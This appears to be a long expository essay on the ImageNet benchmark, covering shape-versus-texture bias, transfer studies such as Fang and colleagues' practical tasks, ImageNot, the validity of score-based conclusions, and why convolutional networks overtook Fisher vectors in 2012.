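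To test whether networks recognise objects by shape or texture, Robert Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant (*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, 2018). When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs chose it about 22% of the time. When the photographs were repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, a ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape about 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original photographs, where texture is usually enough to get the label right. A network's ImageNet score doesn't show whether it recognises a cat by its shape or its fur.

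Recht and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which cruder changes to the validation images (added noise, a fixed rotation or artificial snow) also made standard networks significantly less accurate.

### Retraining for another task

All of these tests left the networks unchanged, but people who want to recognise flowers or tumours usually retrain a network on their own pictures. They need to know whether a design that does better on ImageNet also does better after retraining.

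At first, a better ImageNet score seemed to be a clear sign that a network would do better on other image classification tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other sets of labelled pictures. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 when the network's features were kept fixed and only a new classifier was trained, and 0.96 when the whole network was fine-tuned. A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising straight line, and 0 means no linear trend.

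There were two exceptions. Some common ways of reducing overfitting raised the ImageNet score slightly but made the fixed features much worse for other tasks. On two small datasets with fine distinctions between categories, training on ImageNet first was barely better than starting from scratch.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of those datasets came from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet had. They picked six tasks whose pictures people had taken for a practical purpose. They then fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to recent transformers, with careful tuning for each. Across all 19 the old trend was visible, because AlexNet did badly everywhere. Among networks with an ImageNet accuracy above 70%, little of it was left:

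| Task | Training images | Correlation | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in automatic wildlife cameras | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in human cells | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

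The last column is the better guide, because a correlation tends to shrink over a narrower range. Ten more points on ImageNet came with about three more on proteins and one more on wildlife, but at most half a point on the other four.

A better network can't improve much on a task that is too easy. On handwritten digits, for example, even a mediocre network gets 99% right. Fang and colleagues chose four of their tasks from Kaggle competitions partly to rule out this problem, because the winners' scores show what is possible. For eye disease, the score measures agreement with doctors' grades, with 1 as a perfect match, and the winning entry reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from ResNet-50 by using larger images, more training pictures and more random changes to them. With the same changes, the deeper ResNet-152 got 0.890. Extra changes to colour and shape alone raised the score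 by about 0.03. So there was room for improvement, but it came from changes to the images and training data rather than from better ImageNet designs.

Wildlife is a partial exception, which is understandable because ImageNet contains many pictures of animals. A network that scored 85.4% on ImageNet reached 83.4% on the wildlife camera images, the best result in the study, even though the animals often stood at odd angles or had already left the frame.

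The study covers only six tasks, and they differ from ImageNet in more than the source of their images. An eye scan, for example, has no background or pose, and classifying it doesn't require knowledge of a thousand categories. The study therefore shows that a higher ImageNet score doesn't always help with images other than web photographs, but it doesn't show which difference is responsible.

### ImageNot

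Fine-tuning results depend on both a network's design and what it has learned from ImageNet's photographs. To test the designs separately, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that is the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. They trained six designs that had each raised the ImageNet score on ImageNot from scratch. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that accuracies were quite different from those on ImageNet, but the six designs ranked in the same order and brought similar gains over one another. The improvements of the ImageNet years were therefore not limited to ImageNet.

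This is strong evidence about major steps in design, but six are too few to show much about small ones. It also seems to conflict with an experiment, described by Fang and colleagues, in which another group tested 500 convolutional designs on several datasets, some of them not from the web. ImageNet accuracy predicted the results poorly when the networks were trained from scratch. The two findings are compatible if large steps carry over to other datasets and minor variations don't. ImageNot is also as large as ImageNet and its pictures come from the web, which may not be true of the other datasets.

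### Models that learn from captions

Most competition entries had learned from the same training images, but models that learn from captioned pictures don't share a common training set. Many of these models can classify ImageNet's photographs by choosing the category name that best fits each picture, without any training on ImageNet's labels. This is called zero-shot classification.

ImageNet accuracy is a weaker guide to how these models rank on other datasets. *LOVM* (2023) tested ways of choosing the best such model for a dataset without looking at its images. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every dataset, but their actual order changed from one dataset to the next. Methods that also used a text description of the task predicted these changes better, especially for images other than ordinary photographs and for tasks other than classification.

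A dataset released in August 2026 suggests one reason. *LAION-BVD* (2026) describes models trained on 300 million images whose captions a program had written. They were good at matching pictures with descriptions. In one standard test, up to 87% of pictures had a correct caption among the model's first five choices. On ImageNet they did less well than models trained on captions that people had put on the web. The team counted how often the captions in each collection contained the name of an ImageNet category:

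| Captions of 300 million images | Category names found |
|---|---|
| Written by a program | 21 million |
| Taken from the web | 141 million |

The program's captions were long descriptions of scenes, which seldom contain words such as "Samoyed". A model can hardly choose a word that was rare in its training data, however good its vision is. The team calls this a plausible explanation. Testing it would require adding the missing names to the captions and training the models again.

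### Three conclusions one might draw from a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a method from the theory of psychological testing. An intelligence test yields a number, and whether that number supports a conclusion about someone's ability depends on further assumptions, which one should list and check. They apply this to ImageNet and distinguish three conclusions, each of which needs the one before it:

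| Conclusion about | Conditions |
|---|---|
| New images of the same kind | The models do not depend on the test images. The images are independent draws from one source. There are enough of them. |
| Other datasets | Results are similar on related tasks and images. A score by one measure is informative about other measures. |
| Image classification as such | The task captures what classifying an image involves. The pictures represent their categories. The measure reflects success. |

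The first conclusion is fairly well supported. With 50,000 images, a score near 80% is accurate to within about 0.4 points. The models depend on the test images because researchers had seen years of scores, but evidence from ImageNetV2 and from the similarity of the models suggests that this did little harm. The remaining condition is harder to deal with because nobody can define ImageNet's source exactly. That source includes the judgement of thousands of workers in about 2010, and a slightly different filter can change accuracy by several points.

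The second conclusion does not hold for accuracies. A network that gets 83% on ImageNet may get 72% on a careful imitation of it and far less on ObjectNet. The conclusion holds much better for rankings, and Freiesleben and Zezulka accept it as a claim about rankings, citing ImageNetV2, the 12 datasets of Kornblith and colleagues, the LAION pictures and ImageNot. Nearly all of that evidence comes from web photographs, and the ranking of good networks was close to useless on Fang and colleagues' practical tasks. Rankings by top-1, top-5 and multi-label accuracy also largely agree, though less so among the best networks. Beyer and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between official and corrected accuracy in the weaker half of their networks, and a looser one in the stronger half.

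The third conclusion depends more on argument than on measurement. ImageNet's categories cover a wide range of things that people recognise, and WordNet gives them a reasonable order. But over a tenth of the categories are dog breeds, the names come from an English dictionary, and each picture has only one label. Top-5 error is also an odd measure of success. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" is counted as correct. If it instead names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, it is counted as wrong, though all of those could be sensible answers for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

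### Why rankings held up better than accuracies

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give every image a difficulty and every network a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take σ = 1 and two networks with skills of 1 and 0.5:

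| Test | Skill 1 | Skill 0.5 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, μ = 0 | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Harder, μ = 0.5 | 64% | 50% | 14 points |

Both accuracies fall by more than ten points, the order stays the same, and the better network loses a little less. These invented numbers are close to the actual results on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration, not the true explanation. Still, it shows that a stable ranking requires the same kind of skill to decide the result on both tests. Eye scans, overturned chairs and unfamiliar category names may each require a different kind.

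Rankings also have a statistical advantage because all models are tested on the same images. If two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most 0.17 points. If their mistakes were unrelated and that share were only 62%, the standard error could be as high as 0.28 points. Wrong labels also matter less for rankings, because they usually lower all the models' scores together. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best choice for a benchmark is a single noisy label per image.

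Another of the institute's publications, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, goes further and calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. It also explains why the ImageNet years may have been unusually favourable for ranking models. Models now learn from huge, largely unchecked collections from the web, so a model may lead a ranking merely because its training data resembled the test. The essay proposes fine-tuning all models on the same task data before comparing them, which restores a condition that the ImageNet competition set from the start. Rankings that combine many tasks can also depend on which weak models are included. Adding a few to a popular benchmark for language models can change which strong model comes first.

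## Why 2012 became the turning point

All six teams in the 2012 classification task had the same 1.2 million training photographs, and hand-designed systems had a two-year head start on similar images. Data alone therefore can't explain why the network won by ten percentage points. Most accounts attribute the win to some mixture of large datasets, fast graphics cards and a better method. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one factor while keeping the others fixed, and few experiments come close to doing this.

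### Giving Fisher vectors the same treatment

AlexNet's team trained on cropped and mirrored copies of every photograph, which can also help other kinds of classifier. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues tested how much of the networks' lead came from extras like this. They knew the older method well because their group, Oxford's VGG, had entered the 2012 competition with Fisher vectors.

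The team described the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs in both ways and trained the same kind of linear SVM on each description. In some runs they used ten versions of every photograph, cut from its corners and centre and then mirrored. The scores are mean average precision out of 100:

| Description | Original photographs | Ten versions of each |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (SIFT, 512 clouds) | 65.4 | 68.0 |
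| Network, colour images | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| Network, grey images | 73.6 | 77.0 |

SIFT ignores colour, so the fairest comparison for these Fisher vectors is with the network given only grey images, which scored nine points higher. The ten versions added about three points in every row. If only the colour network had used them, its lead would have been 14.5 points instead of 11.9, and they would have accounted for less than a fifth of that larger lead. These Fisher vectors were also better than the group's earlier ones, which had scored 61.7.

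Adding the Fisher vector to the features of one of the best networks raised the score only from 80.10 to 80.14, so it contributed almost no new useful information for this task.

The comparison has one large weakness, which is that the networks had first learned from the competition's 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the Fisher vectors had only VOC's 5,011 training photographs. The results therefore show which description works better once a network has been trained on ImageNet, but not which method learns more from the same images. A fairer comparison would have used the scores of 1,000 Fisher vector classifiers trained on ImageNet, which Chatfield and colleagues did not try.

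*HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a test in which both methods learned from the same pictures of human cells. Without altered copies of the pictures in the training set, Fisher vectors were right 91.6% of the time and the network 88.9%. With the copies, the network was more accurate. Altered copies did not change which method did better on VOC, probably because the Oxford networks had already seen altered photographs while training on ImageNet. But they can change which method is more accurate when the network is trained from scratch on a modest dataset.

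### How much the number of photographs mattered

The most direct way to test the data explanation would be to train both kinds of system on a tenth, a third and all of ImageNet, and compare how much their accuracy improves. The results described so far come mainly from very small or very large training sets. SIFT features easily beat a plain convolutional network on Caltech 101, which has about 3,000 training photographs, but a convolutional network won on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million. Fisher vectors also benefited from more data, but not nearly as much as the network did.

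The curves therefore cross somewhere in between. Where they cross depends on the network's design, since LeCun's group matched SIFT on the same 3,000 photographs after changing a few operations. ImageNet's size helps explain why the networks' lead appeared in 2012 rather than 2009, though it can't explain a gap between teams that all had ImageNet.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the effect of data with a formula fitted to the ImageNet results of over a hundred models:

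accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computing)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, accuracy is top-1, and computing and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. For AlexNet, both logarithms are 0, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%. With a tenth of the images, D falls to 1.638 and accuracy to 59%.

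A loss of less than two points is hard to believe for a network that overfitted badly even with all the images. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may fail far from the models they fitted it to, and the well-known networks they compare had all trained on at least as many images as AlexNet. The formula can't show how AlexNet would have done if only small datasets had existed, which one would need to know to explain what happened in 2012.

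### Dividing the credit after 2012

The same study divides the credit for later progress between better algorithms, more computing and more data. Dividing it is difficult because the factors work together. Suppose a better design alone would add 10 points, more computing alone would add 6, and both would add 20. Counting the design first gives it 10 points and computing the other 10, while counting computing first gives it 6 and the design 14. Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, which here gives the design 12 points, or 60%, and computing 8.

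One estimate attributes 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to the 50-layer residual network to algorithms and 35% to computing. Data gets no credit because both networks used the same images. From AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer, algorithms and computing get 44% each and data gets 12%. "Algorithms" is a loose label because the formula includes in it anything other than computing and data that improved with the calendar year.

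These shares describe progress from AlexNet onward, so they leave out the step from Fisher vectors to AlexNet. Averaging would not help much with that step anyway. If a result needs photographs, computing and a suitable method, and any two of them are useless without the third, averaging gives each a third of the credit, even if one had been available since 1986 and another had only just arrived.

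According to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), the amount of computing explains 71% of the variance in models' ImageNet performance. The paper's own data cover only deep learning models from 2012 onwards. The 71% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of computing, because later networks usually had better designs as well as more computing.

An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, better isolates the effect of method. Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading zip codes and added later ideas such as ReLUs, dropout and a newer form of gradient descent. These changes cut the error rate by more than half without more data or computing. A miniature Vision Transformer with the same computing did badly, however, so some methods help only on faster machines. The experiment compares old and new ways of training networks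 and does not test hand-designed features.

### Matching AlexNet with less computing

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks until each matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, 79.1% in their version, and counted the arithmetic operations this took. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, a 2019 network, needed 44 times fewer. The computation needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months.

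The factor of 44 depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and stopping there would have lowered the factor to 30.

A factor of 44 would cut AlexNet's five or six days on two graphics cards to about three hours. Cireşan's group had found that a card was 40 to 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so two to five ordinary processors could in principle have done the job in five or six days, if the newer design ran equally well on them. Researchers in 2012 needed graphics cards given what they knew then. They gained much of their later knowledge through experiments on graphics cards, so the contributions of hardware and knowledge are hard to separate.

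Hernandez and Brown say they did not measure AlexNet's own advance. Doing so would require estimating how much computing an older system would have needed to reach the same accuracy, which they believe is a great deal but found too hard to calculate. Fisher vectors might not have reached that accuracy with any amount of computing. In the Oxford tests, doubling the number of Gaussians added one point, and the best hand-designed entries of 2012 were no better than the winner of 2011.

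None of these studies repeats the 2012 contest with only one factor changed. But all the entrants had the same photographs, and graphics cards made for video games were not hard to get, so the method best explains the gap between the entries. The method was already decades old, so data and hardware better explain why the turning point came in 2012.

### Whether the test favoured networks

Dotan and Milli argue that the networks' success partly reflected the contest's conditions, and did not simply show that networks were better. They draw an analogy with two early theories of light, Newton's, which concentrated on refraction, and Huygens's, which concentrated on interference. Someone who compares the two using experiments on refraction will prefer Newton's, but has already decided that refraction matters more. In the same way, a contest with a million labelled photographs and no limit on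 computing suits networks, and a field that adopts it has decided that those conditions matter.

On this view, researchers adopted a standard for judging methods along with the method itself. Dotan and Milli quote the AlexNet paper's prediction that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They also cite measurements showing that the computing used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three and a half months afterwards. Researchers more concerned about privacy or energy use might have rewarded methods that need less data and computing.

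In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critiques and agreed that no benchmark is neutral. The evidence is mixed on whether ImageNet favoured networks in 2012. The organisers fixed the size of the dataset in 2010, when they expected teams to use SIFT, and hand-designed systems then won twice. Krizhevsky had only two graphics cards, so the network did not win through exceptional computing power.

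Networks did make better use of those cards. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, say that other methods could not exploit graphics cards or large datasets as well. Their claim about the cards is technically plausible, because graphics cards work best when a program does a lot of arithmetic on few numbers. AlexNet's convolutional layers used each weight about 285 times per image on average, while a linear classifier uses each weight once. XRCE's training vectors, even after compression, would also have been far too large for the memory of Krizhevsky's cards.

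But researchers had also spent several years learning to run networks on graphics cards, while the leading Fisher vector teams had worked with ordinary processors, so some of the difference may have come from those teams' lack of practice with graphics cards. More practice would have made Fisher vectors faster and allowed more Gaussian clouds and more patches. This probably would not have closed a ten-point gap, since doubling the number of clouds had brought only a small gain.

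Dotan and Milli's argument is stronger for what happened next. R-CNN won on PASCAL VOC, the sceptics' own test, with a network first trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on VOC's photographs would probably have lost, as one did on Caltech 101. To accept R-CNN's win, researchers had to change their standard and allow a system to learn from a million labelled photographs from elsewhere. They had a practical reason to allow this, since the trained networks were free to download and people who want to find cars in photographs seldom care where the features came from.

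### How benchmarks narrowed research

A benchmark had overturned an established approach once before. Koch and Peterson describe DARPA's first speech recognition contest of this kind, which in 1987 compared a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical model from a company called BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model was slightly more accurate, though this might have been luck. The next year, when five more teams competed, it won clearly.

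Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made this possible by reducing the many qualities researchers valued in a method to one, accuracy. In the 1990s, machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so researchers could credit a method for learning from few examples. Tables of final scores later largely replaced these plots. When several families of methods were about equally accurate, researchers could prefer one because it was easy to explain or came with mathematical guarantees. Those reasons counted for less once networks were far more accurate.

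Koch and Peterson's count of publications from 1993 to 2018 shows papers on neural networks rising sharply in 2013. The number of papers on other methods stayed flat while the field grew, so their share shrank. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on incentives. If a paper needs a record score to get noticed, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the current record.

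The incentive to work on whichever method is ahead is a good explanation of how fast researchers moved after 2012, but a poor one of why they moved towards networks. Before 2012, when Fisher vectors and deformable part models held the records, the same incentive encouraged researchers to keep refining those methods. Something else had to put a network ahead first, and that took a group willing to spend years on a method that scored poorly on the usual photograph tests.

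*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large networks excelled at accuracy, which is all a benchmark measures, and were so opaque that reviewers found it harder to judge them any other way. The rejection of LeCun's paper around 2012 fits this account, because reviewers wanted insight into how to design a vision system and could learn little from a network beyond its score.

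An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is more positive, calling the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". Koch and Peterson also say that benchmarks sped up progress. They complain that other methods were never developed, but it is hard to tell how good those methods would have been.

### Two camps that only partly fit

Cardon and colleagues place 2012 in a much older conflict between two camps of researchers. The symbolic camp held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and tried to write those rules down, while the connectionist camp held that intelligent behaviour emerges from many simple connected units. Symbolic researchers dominated artificial intelligence from the 1960s and long kept connectionists from getting funding and taking part in conferences. In this account, the success of neural networks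 looks like the return of the connectionists.

This describes the history of AI as a whole better than it describes the argument in Florence. The losing teams in 2012 also used classifiers that learned from labelled photographs, rather than hand-written rules for recognising a dog. Cardon and colleagues mapped the 100 authors most often cited in papers about AI, and Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the theory behind SVMs, appears on the connectionist side with Hinton and LeCun. Even the anonymous witness to the workshop says the sceptics "weren't exactly formal logic people".

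A dispute within machine learning resembles the one in vision more closely. Supporters of support vector machines (SVMs) objected that training a network is not a convex problem. One pioneer of deep learning in France recalls that for years, whenever the group submitted a paper, the answer was "they're not convex!" In 2007, after a leading machine learning conference rejected their papers, the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio held their own meeting in a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

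LeCun answered that if a method works and the theory can't explain why, the theory needs changing. He was in effect choosing how to judge methods, and judging them by accuracy on large collections of real data favored networks. Cardon and colleagues emphasize this point, and Dotan and Milli make a similar one. The quarrel continued after 2012. At a conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. According to Koch and Peterson, LeCun replied that preferring methods because one has a theory for them is like looking for lost keys under a street light.

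Convexity was probably a supporting argument for vision researchers. Their simpler reason to ignore networks was that networks had done badly on their photographs. The witness from Florence remembers that LeCun visited the laboratory with a ten-layer network that worked no better than its predecessors, and that he blamed the lack of data.

### Why earlier wins changed fewer minds

Schmidhuber's group had won four contests with convolutional networks before the ImageNet result, but only the ImageNet result changed the field. Dotan and Milli attribute this mainly to the size of the dataset.

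The size of the dataset cannot fully explain why 2012 became the turning point. The same group had trained a network on nearly a million images of Chinese characters, in far more categories than the ImageNet competition had. But recognizing dogs, ladles and geysers in photographs was much closer to the problem vision researchers were trying to solve than recognizing characters or traffic signs.

The size of the improvement helps explain why ImageNet was the turning point, but only when measured in percentage points. The network's error rate was almost ten points lower than that of the best hand-designed method on ImageNet, and between three and four points lower on Chinese characters and traffic signs. As a proportion of errors removed, the improvement on ImageNet was an unremarkable 37%, compared with 35% on Chinese characters and 86% on traffic signs. A hand-designed system already recognised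 96% of the traffic signs, so few people had a pressing reason to learn a new method for the rest.

The contest's standing probably mattered more than either number. The 2012 rivals included Oxford, Amsterdam, Tokyo and XRCE, among the strongest groups working with hand-designed features, so weak opposition could not explain the result. Vision researchers already knew the contest because it had begun as what Dotan and Milli call a "taster" beside PASCAL VOC, and prominent ones attended Krizhevsky's presentation of the network in Florence.

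The timing also helped. Hand-designed entries had stopped improving on ImageNet and in VOC's detection task, so researchers gave up less by switching than they would have in 2010. Deep networks had already succeeded in speech recognition. Dotan and Milli quote Matthew Zeiler, the 2013 winner, who called those results very promising but said that they "didn't take off publicly as much".

A last difference, which became clear only in 2013, was that other researchers could use features from a network trained on ImageNet to recognize birds, rooms or flowers. A network trained on traffic signs would probably have been of little use for these tasks. The ImageNet result therefore spread to people who had no interest in the contest.

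### If there had been no competition

How much later the change would have come depends on which of its causes had been missing. Suppose first that Li's team had published ImageNet in 2009 but never organised a contest.

Without the ImageNet competition, the shift might have come only slightly later, because nearly everything else was in place. Sutskever and Krizhevsky had the idea and the program, and the groups of Schmidhuber and LeCun were training similar networks. Koch and Peterson date Google's deep learning group to 2011. Graphics cards were getting faster every year, so a run that took Krizhevsky most of a week would soon have taken others a day or two. One of these groups would probably have produced a similar network by 2014. It could then have won, as R-CNN did, on PASCAL VOC, a contest that vision researchers already trusted.

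The argument that the shift would have taken much longer without the competition is that a good network would not have been enough to persuade the field. Krizhevsky's team developed theirs on the 2010 competition's images and could compare it with published scores from leading groups. Without those images and scores, the team would have had to choose its own categories and run the rival methods itself, and a sceptic could have said it had run them badly. Convolutional networks had been excellent at reading digits since the 1990s, yet most vision researchers had still moved to SVMs. Very few people could have kept trying, since the witness from Florence says that only five laboratories in the world knew how to get such networks to work.

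A delay of one to three years seems more likely than a longer one, though this is a guess. The networks' advantage was large, and anyone with the photographs and a graphics card could have checked it. Their success in speech recognition would also have kept companies interested. Acceptance might have taken several papers instead of one, but for a longer delay, researchers would have had to keep ignoring gains of ten points or more on their own tests.

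Without the ImageNet collection, the delay could have been much longer. Li had struggled to get funding for it, and VOC was hard to expand. The next group to label a million varied photographs might well have worked at a company such as Google, which had the money and computers but less reason to share the photographs.
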